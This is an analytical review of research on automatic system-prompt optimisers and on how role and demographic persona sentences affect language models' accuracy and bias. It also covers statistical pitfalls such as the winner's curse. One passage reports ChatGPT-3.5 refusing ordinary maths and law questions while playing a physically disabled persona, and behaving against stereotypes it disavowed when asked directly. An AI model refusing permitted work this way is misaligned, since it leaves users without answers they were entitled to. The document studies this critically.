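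The search therefore tests only 27 new system prompts, all by the same writer, whereas the 2026 version of SPRIG started with 9,000 sentences. Scoring only compares the prompts it is given, so if the starting prompt and all 27 candidates open with "You are a...", the search cannot show whether the model would do better without that opening.

The method raises average scores. On 14 tasks not used in the search, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, averaged 32.2 points with "You are a helpful assistant", 35.0 with a SPRIG prompt and 41.4 with a single MetaSPO prompt for all fields. The comparison probably understates SPRIG, because Choi and colleagues ran it for three rounds to keep the amount of computation similar, while its designers used 25. The MetaSPO prompt also lowered some scores, including those on two tasks that required short answers from supplied documents, which fell from 15.1 to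 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7.

MetaSPO's prompts also carry over to other models. Prompts developed on Llama 3.2 3B raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on reviews and reasoning from 55.9 to 70.1, about as much as prompts developed on the 8B model did. This gives developers a reason to reuse one optimised prompt in several products. If the prompt contains a sentence that causes bias, they will copy that too, though it may not have the same effect on every model.

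### Where the identities come from

MetaSPO instructs the writing model to review the current system prompt, take account of the analysis and write a better prompt that generalises to various tasks. These instructions include no request for a role, yet all six optimised prompts that Choi and colleagues published open with an identity. The medical one begins by describing "a knowledgeable and analytical assistant specializing in medical topics", and the one for puzzles begins "You are a logical reasoning assistant". None of the six names a human occupation, as "You are a professor" would, but they are more specific than the "helpful assistant" they replaced.

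In one published example of such a change, the model had to track coloured balls as five players swapped them. At the third swap it gave Dave the blue ball instead of the red one, which made its final answer wrong. The writing model attributed this and other mistakes to the vagueness of the system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". Its revision introduced the logical reasoning assistant and four guidelines about working step by step and checking for contradictions.

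A bookkeeping error had thus contributed to the new identity in the prompt. The same revision added the guidelines, so any gain may be due to them alone, and Choi and colleagues do not report an ablation of the opening sentence. The writing model's diagnosis is not good evidence that the identity helped either, because a prompt can improve for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes the gains from this kind of written criticism to trying varied prompts and keeping the ones that score well.

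A writing model can also introduce a bias without using a role. The MetaSPO prompt for product reviews includes a rule that small complaints should generally not outweigh strong positive emotions. This may be a good rule for predicting star ratings, which the search rewarded. The same rule would hide some safety problems in a system that checks customer feedback for them.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes another optimiser of this kind, which gives the writing model more information. The program keeps a pool of prompts, picks one and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then rewrites the prompt using the reasoning and tool outputs it led to, the scores, and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. If the new version scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

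GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that have the top score on at least one validation question. It drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every question, then picks among the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on many questions. This keeps the pool varied, but it also lets a prompt with a peculiar persona stay in the pool for a while because it scores best on a few questions. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

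None of these steps calls for an expert identity. Agrawal and colleagues print an example prompt for a system that answers questions by searching for documents in two stages. The starting prompt was a single line with no role, and the optimised version has several sections of advice but still no role. In MetaSPO's example run, the starting prompt described an assistant and the final prompt described a more specialised one. Both cases fit the idea that a model rewriting a prompt tends to keep its form. But they differ in task, method and instructions, so a proper test would run the same optimiser twice, once from a starting prompt with a role and once from one without.

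Unplanned content can also enter a prompt from the training cases. The advice in the GEPA example includes the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 as a sample query, which evidently comes from a case the writing model had seen. If the training cases were job applications, the advice might include details about particular applicants. GEPA can also use written explanations from human graders as feedback, so if a grader marked down an answer for a prejudiced reason, the writing model could turn that reason into an instruction.

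In *PromptWizard*, Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues have a language model criticise a prompt, write new practice examples that target the prompt's weaknesses, and refine the instructions and examples together. By design, the method also adds a statement of the task's purpose and an expert persona, so finding a persona in a PromptWizard prompt does not show that the persona raised the score.

### Automatic search in working products

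*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetic search like SPRIG's that changes the system prompt of a live support assistant, typically once a week. A language model writes the first set of prompts from the company's business rules, so there is no fixed list of sentences. The search can alter the assistant's tone, its use of tools and the structure of its replies.

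If a prompt breaks a business rule, this system discards it or gives it a fitness score of zero, however accurate it is. A rule about demographic bias could be enforced the same way, but the system would have to test the assistant's answers as well as the prompt's wording.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole system on real customers for two weeks, randomly assigning half of them to it. The share of product and technical questions that the assistant resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations it completed alone rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. The new system also changed how the assistant retrieves documents and how the company evaluates it, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the prompt. A separate test of the prompt search used only 30 cases, and the best prompt's score rose from 20 correct to 22.

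During the trial, the LinkedIn team also monitored customer satisfaction, escalations to staff, response time, user feedback and moderation incidents, and none got worse. The team does not report any of these results by gender, race or age. The average can rise even when a smaller group does worse. For example, if nine tenths of customers gained 11 points and the remaining tenth lost 9, the average would rise by 9 points.

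Zhu and colleagues used their optimiser, SAGE, on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The main target was the share of users who came back the next day. Over eight rounds of live tests, this share rose by an estimated 13% in relative terms, corrected for the tendency of winning prompts to have been lucky. The team rejected any prompt that did worse on tests for safety or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so such limits are evidently practical in a commercial search. Selecting prompts for retention could also favour a change of persona for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, it could favour a warmer manner that some groups of users like more than others.

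### FairGap: testing an optimised prompt on pairs of users

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimised system prompt directly for demographic bias. Its benchmark, FairGap, measures how much a language model's recommendations of films, books or games change when the user's stated gender, age or race changes. It uses counterfactual pairs of prompts, which contain the same list of things the user liked and differ in only one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

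The Output Bias Score (OBS) compares the two lists of ten recommendations. Let A_d be the share of items that the lists have in common in their first d places. Then

OBS = 1 − Σ_d w_d × A_d, for d = 1 to 10

The weight w_d falls by 10% with each place down the list, so differences near the top count most. Identical lists score 0, and lists with nothing in common score 1. If two lists of the same ten films differ only in the order of the top two, OBS is about 0.15, and if they differ only in the order of the last two, it is below 0.01. These figures assume that the weights add up to 1. The paper's formula omits that scaling and would give identical lists a score of 0.35, but several reported averages are lower than that, so the researchers must have scaled the weights.

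The Internal Bias Score (IBS) compares the model's activations at the last token of the two prompts. With h_ℓ for the activations at layer ℓ,

IBS = Σ_ℓ v_ℓ × (1 − cos(h_ℓ(woman), h_ℓ(man)))

The sum covers four layers, spaced evenly through the model. The weight v_ℓ is larger for layers where a simple classifier can identify the user's gender more reliably. A score of 0 means the activations point in the same direction for both users.

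The test of the optimised prompt used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with film preferences from the MovieLens dataset and pairs that differed in gender. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues compared three prompts, two of them hand-written. The simpler hand-written prompt put everything in one block and opened with "You are a movie recommender system." The more structured one moved the role and the rules into a system message and left the user's profile in the user message. The third kept that user message and replaced the system message with one from MetaSPO.

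MetaSPO optimised the system prompt for genre recall, which reflects how well the recommendations cover the film genres a user likes. The search used a recommendation task with no demographic attributes and no fairness measure, so it never compared recommendations for women with those for men.

With the simple prompt, OBS was 0.288 and IBS was 0.007, and the two scores were almost unrelated across users (rank correlation 0.064). All three figures changed modestly under the other two prompts. In this case, a search that rewarded only usefulness left the bias in place, and recommendations still differed between women and men with the same tastes. Users with large differences in their lists were still not reliably the ones with large internal differences.

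The paper also includes a table showing lower output bias with optimised prompts in six conditions, and recommends prompt optimisation partly on that basis. It presents three of the six entries as estimates that assume a reduction of about 5%. It labels the other three as measurements, but each optimised figure is also 5% below the starting value, for example 0.380 against 0.400, so they seem to rest on the same assumption. The table is therefore poor evidence that optimisation makes recommendations fairer.

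### What the three-prompt comparison leaves open

The comparison covers one model, one dataset and one attribute. It is also a mild case, because Llama-3.1-8B with the simple prompt had the lowest OBS for gender of the six models on the film data. The same model scored 0.620 for age and 0.862 for race, and the optimised prompt's effect on those differences is unknown.

The fairness test also cannot show what the role sentence contributed. Both hand-written prompts tell the model that it is a recommender system, so there is no version without a role to compare them with. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues do not print the optimised prompt. It may well open by giving the model a role, as the six published MetaSPO prompts do, but the effect of that sentence could not be separated from the effects of the others.

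OBS counts every difference between the lists, whether or not anyone is worse off. FairGap also measures how well the recommendations match the genres in a user's history. For this model, the average gap between the two versions of a user was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The woman and the man received different films that fitted their tastes about equally well. The choice of films could still reflect stereotyping, for example if the model offered romances to one and thrillers to the other, but the score does not show whether it does.

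Some of the difference may come just from rewording the sentence. When the researchers replaced "in their 20s" and "in their 50s" with "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old", OBS for age fell from 0.620 to 0.469, although the ages hardly changed. Pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite colour, would show how much the lists vary when no demographic attribute is involved. Without that comparison, 0.288 is an upper estimate of the effect of gender.

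IBS depends even more on where in the prompt researchers measure it. For the same model and gender pairs, it was 0.007 at the last token, 0.040 averaged over the words that state the gender, and 0.00005 averaged over the whole prompt. The score is therefore useful for comparing prompts measured the same way, but a single value means little alone.

The researchers also sorted users into four groups by whether their output and internal differences were high or low. About 20% of users had similar lists despite a relatively large internal difference, which an audit of outputs would miss. All four groups contained users under all three prompts, but this was certain in advance because the method for setting the boundaries rules out any division that leaves a group empty. The researchers present this as a sign that the pattern is stable, but the evidence for that has to come from the scores themselves.

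### Smaller internal differences, larger output differences

If a model's activations differ between women and men, removing that difference might seem a direct way to make its recommendations fairer. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues tried this on two Qwen models. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the "woman" prompts and for the "man" prompts and took the difference between the averages as a gender direction, v, scaled to length 1. In the five layers where the averages differed most, they then removed the part of the activations h that lay along it:

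h′ = h − (h · v) v

They applied the change while the model read the prompt, and let it write its recommendations normally.

| Model and data | IBS before | IBS after | OBS before | OBS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

In all three cases, internal differences shrank while output differences grew. On Qwen3-32B, the internal score fell to about an eighth of its earlier value and the output score more than doubled. The researchers suggest that removing the direction destabilises the recommendations and that gender also affects them through other parts of the activations.

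The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing a random direction from the same layers would show whether any interference of this kind makes the lists diverge, but the researchers don't report that control. They also used the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the same would happen with an optimised prompt. It does show that a low IBS doesn't prove recommendations are fair. An optimiser that rewarded a low IBS could select a system prompt under which the lists for women and men differ more than before.

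## The 162-role experiment: what occupations and relationships do to factual accuracy

An optimiser that rewards accuracy should keep a role instruction only if the role makes answers more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used role sentences from this study in SPRIG, whose search kept roles less often than chance. Three researchers worked on both studies.

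### One sentence, 162 ways

The roles cover six kinds of relationship, such as family, work and school, and eight fields of expertise, such as law, medicine and mathematics. A count of the published list gives 50 relationships ("mother", "boss", "best friend"), 92 human occupations or similar roles, and 20 AI systems, such as "Legal Research AI" and "helpful assistant". Many of the occupations come from Garg and colleagues' 2018 study of a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes, which may be why the list includes blacksmiths, weavers and housekeepers.

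Zheng and colleagues put each role into four sentences: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and the same two with "Imagine" in front. They used 2,410 questions across 26 subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. In the last three families, the role sentence was the whole system prompt, and the control was the same question without a system prompt. With 162 roles, four sentences per role and 2,410 questions, each model gave about 1.56 million answers with a role.

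For most roles, accuracy did not differ significantly from the control, and some roles lowered it. Zheng and colleagues chart the spread between roles but give no single figure for it. They told the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to reply with only the number of the chosen option, so the experiment could not test whether a role improved these models' written reasoning.

The first version of the study, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion. It tested 162 roles on three older models and reported that adding a role raised performance by at least 20% over the question alone. The final version dropped two of those models and added newer ones, and the gain disappeared. One possible reason is that a weak model often fails to give a usable answer to a bare question, and almost any introductory sentence helps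 with that. The reversal shows how much a result about roles can depend on the models and the control.

### Matching roles and gendered roles

Prompting guides often recommend a role that fits the subject. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, matching roles scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the others (p < 0.01), or about ten more correct answers in 2,410. With so many answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. But the matching was coarse. The law category contains only "lawyer" and "bailiff", and natural science includes "teacher", so better-chosen roles might improve accuracy more.

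Zheng and colleagues also compared masculine, feminine and gender-neutral words for the same relationships. Gender-neutral words led to the highest accuracy, followed by masculine words such as "father" and "husband", then feminine words such as "mother" and "wife". They consider this a possible sign of implicit bias and advise developers to prefer neutral roles.

The evidence for that advice is thin. In the first version, neutral words did significantly better than feminine ones (p = 0.0045), but the difference between masculine and feminine words was not significant. The final version's list of matched words has ten masculine, ten feminine and only two neutral words, "partner" and "parent", so an unusual result for either one could shift the neutral average.

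The role word can describe either the user or the model, and an average over all four sentences mixes the two cases. If accuracy falls under "You are talking to a mother", mothers may be getting worse answers than fathers, which is a form of allocative bias. If it falls under "You are a mother", the model performs worse in that persona, whoever the user is.

### The best role per question

Even if no role helps with every question, a program might pick a good one for each. Zheng and colleagues tried this with the largest model they had in each family. They used 70% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and compared several methods with choosing a role at random:

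- using the role that did best on the training questions, either overall or within the question's subject
- using the role whose wording is most similar to the question
- training a classifier to predict which roles would lead to the right answer.

Most methods did only slightly better than a random role, and on Qwen they did worse. The classifier nevertheless reached an F1 score of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-72B, probably because a strong model answers many questions correctly under nearly every role, and those correct answers are easy to predict. Choosing a role can help only on questions where the roles lead to different answers.

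Accuracy rose substantially when Zheng and colleagues chose the best role for each test question after seeing the results. They treat this as an upper bound because choosing roles this way requires the correct answers, which aren't available for new questions.

The upper bound also exaggerates what roles can do. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question with four options and makes an independent guess under each role. With ten roles, the chance that at least one guess is right is

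1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

With 162 roles it is almost 100%. Real answers under different roles are far from independent, but the example shows that hindsight can produce a large gain even if no role contains useful information. Running the same analysis with 162 meaningless sentences would show how much of the gain comes from having many tries.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for features that predict a good role. Accuracy tended to be higher when the role used more common words, the prompt was more natural, or the prompt was more similar to the question, but these links were weak and varied between models. For example, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B and −0.02 on Qwen2.5-72B.

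### Three requirements for a persona

Zheng and colleagues measured the effects of roles. Luz de Araujo and colleagues started with three requirements for those effects: expert personas should not lower the score, irrelevant details should not change it, and relevant attributes should change it in the expected direction.

They call the last of these requirements "fidelity". To measure it, they ranked personas by education, by how closely their field matched the task, and by specialisation (for example, history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation). They then compared the expected order with the order of the actual scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. If C pairs of personas are in the expected order, D pairs are reversed and there are no ties,

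τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The value of τ is 1 when the six education levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, fall in the expected order, and −1 when that order is exactly reversed. The six levels form 15 pairs, so if only the college and graduate personas swap places, τ is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87.

Expert personas usually met the first requirement, but often without improving accuracy. Personas that named one field for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology", had no significant average effect. Accuracy rose on average when another model wrote a focused or very narrow expert role for each question. A fixed system prompt cannot tailor the role this way, because the developer writes it before the questions arrive. Even tailored roles sometimes reduced accuracy. With very narrow expert roles, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

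Fidelity varied by model. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the order of the roles' education levels on 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points per level of education, 0.8 per level of specialisation and only 0.2 per step towards the task's own field. The last figure is consistent with the small effect of matching roles in Zheng and colleagues' study.

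Irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours caused the clearest failures, often lowering scores. Larger models were not significantly more robust. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. They also tried having the models answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. These methods made the two models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but tended to make smaller models worse. A developer therefore can't rely on an extra instruction to cancel a persona's side effects.

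### Expert roles in tests from 2026

Tests from 2026 disagree about expert roles, partly because they measure different things. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded out of ten, expert personas raised information-extraction scores by 0.65 and lowered coding scores by the same amount.

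Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions, which helps with format and tone but interferes with recalling facts. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. On these models, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, and experts in the subject did no better than random personas. They attribute the gain to the longer prompt. If so, an optimiser could keep "You are a physicist" when any sentence of similar length would have worked as well.

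Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for expert roles in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined roles such as mathematician and physician with step-by-step instructions, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points.

The largest gain was on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options, where Gemma 3 12B scored 21% with a plain prompt, 23% with "Let's think step by step" and 67% with a role. This probably doesn't reflect a gain in mathematical ability. Without a role, the model scored close to the 20% expected from random guessing, yet it solved over 85% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. The low scores may instead reflect how the model worded its answers. The scoring program looks for the first text that resembles an answer, such as a capital letter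 from A to E, so a change of wording can change the score.

How Khan and colleagues chose the roles also matters. Across five OpenAI models and the four largest open models they tested on AQuA-RAT, roles from a fixed list beat both prompts without a role on seven of the nine. When each model named a suitable role for itself, that role beat both on only three. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Khan and colleagues had picked the role from the list by its benchmark score on GPT-4o mini, so part of its advantage may come from that selection.

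Roles sometimes lowered accuracy too. On OpenBookQA, a test of common sense and elementary science, Phi-4 scored 73% with a plain prompt and 40% with a role from the list. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested a leading model from late 2026, so their results don't show how much a role affects the accuracy of today's strongest systems.

### No average gain does not mean no effect

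Suppose a role turns 100 wrong answers into right ones and 100 right answers into wrong ones in a set of 2,410 questions. Accuracy is unchanged, but the role has changed the result on 8% of the questions. Average accuracy wouldn't show whether the losses fell mainly on one subject or, in a real application, on one group of people.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts both the answers that become correct and the answers that become wrong when an optimiser revises a prompt. It finds that new errors can appear even when average accuracy rises. Some answers also changed when the researchers ran the same prompt again, so a fair count of a role's effects needs a repeat run of the prompt without the role, to show how many answers change by chance.

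A role can change the quality of an answer as well as its correctness. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Average of six marks | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
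|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.39 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert role | 4.37 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Specialist role chosen by a model | 4.38 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The average scores are nearly equal, but the roles made answers deeper and less clear. The specialist role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). A single judging model gave the scores and may have mistaken technical vocabulary for depth, but the drop in clarity shows that the role did change the answers. A fitness score based on the average would treat the role as nearly neutral.

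### How a search can select a role by luck

The score of a prompt on a limited set of questions is its true accuracy plus some luck. Suppose a role changes the result on a share q of questions, equally often for better and for worse, so that its true effect is zero. On n questions, the standard error of its measured effect, which is the typical size of the luck, is then about

√(q / n)

With q = 5% and n = 100, this is 2.2 percentage points. A single role is as likely to lose 2 points as to gain them, but an optimiser compares many roles and keeps the best. If K roles all have zero true effect, the expected lead of the luckiest is

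κ_K × √(q / n)

Here κ_K is the expected largest value among K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.0 for four roles, 1.8 for 16 and 2.7 for 162. With q = 5%, the luckiest role would appear to raise accuracy by the following amounts.

| Roles compared | Gain on 100 questions | Gain on 2,410 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 16 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
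| 162 | 6.0 points | 1.2 points |

This is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. It treats the chance variation in each role's score as independent, but some of that variation is shared because the optimiser compares every role with the same starting prompt on the same questions. If half of the variance is shared, the figures fall by about 30%.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts using feedback on mistakes. Starting from an already good prompt, they let GEPA select new prompts on 16 validation questions and tested the winners on 600 others. On the 16 questions, accuracy seemed to rise by 25 points in each of two classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The exaggeration was much smaller with 256 validation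 questions, where the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains 0.8 and 1.9.

*SPLICE* (2026) describes another optimiser with the same problem. In one sentence sentiment classification test, the winning prompt raised the validation score from 54.0% to 59.9%, but on separate test questions it scored 56.3%, against 56.2% for the starting prompt. More of the improvement carried over in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, where gains on new questions averaged about 61% of the validation gains. These experiments optimised whole instructions rather than roles, but the same statistical reasoning applies to a role sentence.

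This kind of selection especially affects roles because most of them have little true effect on accuracy. A role that truly raised accuracy by 10 points would usually beat roles that scored well by chance. When the real differences are a few tenths of a point, a test on 100 questions will still put one role first, but it can't reliably identify the best one.

That winner is also likely to change many answers. If a role changes the result on 20% of questions, its measured effect on accuracy has twice the standard error of a role that changes 5%. On 100 questions, the first role has about a 9% chance of showing a false gain of at least 6 points, compared with 0.4% for the second. A search on a small validation set can therefore favour roles that change many answers, even if they do not improve accuracy.

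The developer then gets the role's side effects without the accuracy that seemed to justify them. If "You are a professor" scores best by chance and also makes the model harsher towards some applicants, the harshness may remain after the apparent accuracy gain disappears on new questions.

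## Demographic identities: reasoning, decisions and placement in the prompt

A role that leaves average accuracy unchanged can still change how a model reasons or whom it favours. Demographic identities are a good test of this because a person's sex, race or disability should make no difference to most tasks. Few developers would write "You are a physically disabled person" in a help desk's system prompt, but such details reach prompts in other ways. Researchers use personas to simulate voters and customers, and chatbots with a memory feature save facts about their users. An optimiser can also invent an identity, as when Llama2-70B put an elderly male patient into a prompt for school mathematics.

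A demographic description can apply to the model ("You are a woman") or to the user ("You are talking to a woman"), as with "mother" and "father" in the 162-role experiment. A drop in accuracy directly means worse answers for women only when the description applies to the user.

### A physically disabled persona loses a third of its score

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested whether a demographic persona changes how well a model reasons. They used 19 personas covering disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation, and worked mainly with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. Each persona answered questions from 24 datasets, 22 from the MMLU exam collection and two others covering sports and Python programming.

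The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, using one of three wordings. One wording was "You are" followed by the persona and the sentence "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." They ran each wording three times and averaged the nine results.

The physically disabled persona scored on average 33% lower than the able-bodied one in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 60% to 40%. The gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. A religious persona scored on average more than 35% lower than the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant overall loss.

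Gupta and colleagues report bias in 80% of the personas, but this count is lenient because a persona needed a significant drop on only one of 24 datasets to qualify. The size and consistency of the disability gap are stronger evidence of bias.

### Refusals and silent errors

When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 said that disability does not affect mathematical ability. But when it played a physically disabled person, it often refused to do the mathematics and gave the disability as the reason. It also declined a law question, saying it was physically unable to do legal research. Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% of errors for the personas defined by race, gender or politics.

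A developer can find refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "As a physically disabled person". To look for errors without such a warning, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered for both. The disability gap shrank but did not disappear, and other pairs still differed widely. On college mathematics, for example, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because it comes from a single run on at most 99 questions. Silent errors are still a more serious problem for users than refusals, because nothing in the reply shows that the answer is wrong.

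The researchers then tried to remove the bias by adding one of three single-sentence instructions to the system prompt: not to refuse, to avoid stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. They tested each instruction on two pairs of personas, with four datasets per pair. None helped much, and the third widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. A sentence like SPRIG's "Avoid stereotyping and provide balanced perspectives" is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is fair, even if the optimiser keeps it.

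Adding an occupation worked much better. The gap shrank considerably when the persona was "a physically disabled historian" for history questions or "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal ones. However, the developer has to know the subject in advance to choose the occupation. A general version that told the model to assume it was an expert in whatever subject came up did not work as well.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

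The effect already varied between models in 2023, and it can get worse when a model is updated. Gupta and colleagues tried 12 of the personas on three other models, with one wording and one run. On GPT-4-Turbo, only five of the 12 differed significantly from "a human", and the disability gap was far smaller. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the June version, with significant losses for all 12 personas.

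More recent studies used different tasks, so they do not give a comparable figure for the disability gap. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested models as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. They used a short exchange at the start of the conversation to assign 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. Race and origin personas changed the results on database queries by less than 3 points, but the effects were much larger in a competitive card game.

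| Model | No persona | Black | White | Asian | From Africa | From Europe | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign of human-like stereotypes, but the table only weakly supports this. Seventeen of the 18 persona scores are below the score with no persona, and the baseline had no opening exchange, so some of the loss may come from having any persona. Testing a neutral persona, such as "a human", would have shown how much. The differences between personas also don't follow one stereotype. The White persona scored higher than the Black persona on DeepSeek-V3 but lower on the other two models.

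*Persona Non Grata* (2026) shows why such rankings need caution. Guerra-Solano and Li tested 41 personas on five small open models with about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and repeated the test under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. The best and worst personas differed between a stable combination and an unstable one, so one prompt can't establish that a model is biased against a particular group. They suggest that some gaps that look like stereotyping, including those in *Bias Runs Deep*, may have another cause.

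This is a fair warning about small gaps, but it doesn't explain the disabled persona's result. That gap remained after averaging over three wordings, appeared on nearly every dataset and came with refusals in which the model gave the disability as the reason.

Some other recent results are mild. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that demographic personas had very small effects on classification overall but consistently lowered Qwen3-32B's performance. *Invisible Influences* (2026) compared bias under different personas in five models and found that it varied most in GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-R1 damped it.

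These tests suggest that demographic personas now do less damage on questions with short, checkable answers but still have large effects on some multi-step tasks. None of the tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Personas that the model writes itself

Many decisions, unlike exam questions, have no right answer. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) used a two-step method to study whether models make different choices when they act as members of different groups.

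1. The model receives one demographic attribute, such as "female", and a scenario. It writes a persona with a name, a background, a personality and the person's expected behaviour in that scenario.
2. The same model receives the persona as its own identity and chooses between two actions.

The researchers used three gender identities, six racial or ethnic groups and five political positions. In the four scenarios, the agent had to decide whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut rather than a plumber. Each of the 14 attributes had 100 personas in every scenario, so each of the six models made 14 × 4 × 100 = 5,600 decisions.

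They measured the results with the demographic parity difference (DPD). If r_g is the share of agents in group g who choose a given action,

DPD = max_g r_g − min_g r_g

If 60 of 100 male agents, 75 of 100 female agents and 80 of 100 non-binary agents evacuate, the DPD is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. This figure leaves out the middle group and does not show which group had the highest rate, so it is best to report each group's rate as well.

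Chance also tends to push the DPD above zero, even when the groups' underlying rates are equal. If every agent had a 50% chance of evacuating, the expected DPD would be about 0.08 for three groups of 100 and about 0.13 for six, because more groups make an extreme result more likely. Li, Shirado and Das therefore simulated the DPD for groups with equal rates, and counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded 95% of the simulated values.

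Some of their differences were close to the maximum. When GPT-4o played Asian agents in the protest scenario, 99 of 100 followed the official advice and stayed away. All 100 Black agents and all 100 Native American agents joined the protest, so the DPD was 0.99. The Asian agents' explanations often mentioned safety or respect for authority, while the Black agents' often mentioned standing up for their beliefs or community. In the career scenario, 198 of 200 conservative agents chose to be plumbers.

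### What models answer and what their agents choose

To compare these decisions with the models' stated views, the researchers also asked the models direct questions. Each question described a decision, such as evacuating, and asked which group the person who made it most likely belonged to. The model could answer "unknown". Three groupings and four scenarios gave 12 cases for each model.

| Model | Significant cases when asked | Mean DPD when asked | Significant cases when acting | Mean DPD when acting |
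|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 0.808 | 2 | 0.069 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.741 | 10 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.083 | 11 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's answers showed almost no bias when it was asked about its views, but its decisions differed significantly in 11 of the 12 cases. A developer who tested a model only with such questions would miss nearly all of these differences. ChatGPT-3.5 showed the same contrast in the disability experiment, where its answers rejected the stereotype but its later behaviour was consistent with it.

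The number of significant cases is a safer comparison than the two averages, which are not on the same scale. A model that always answers "unknown" when asked gets a DPD of 0, while a model with a slight leaning gets 1 if it gives the same answer every time. GPT-4o's average of 0.083 is one twelfth, which is consistent with one case at 1 and the rest at about 0. In that case, it named a liberal as the likely protester in all 500 trials.

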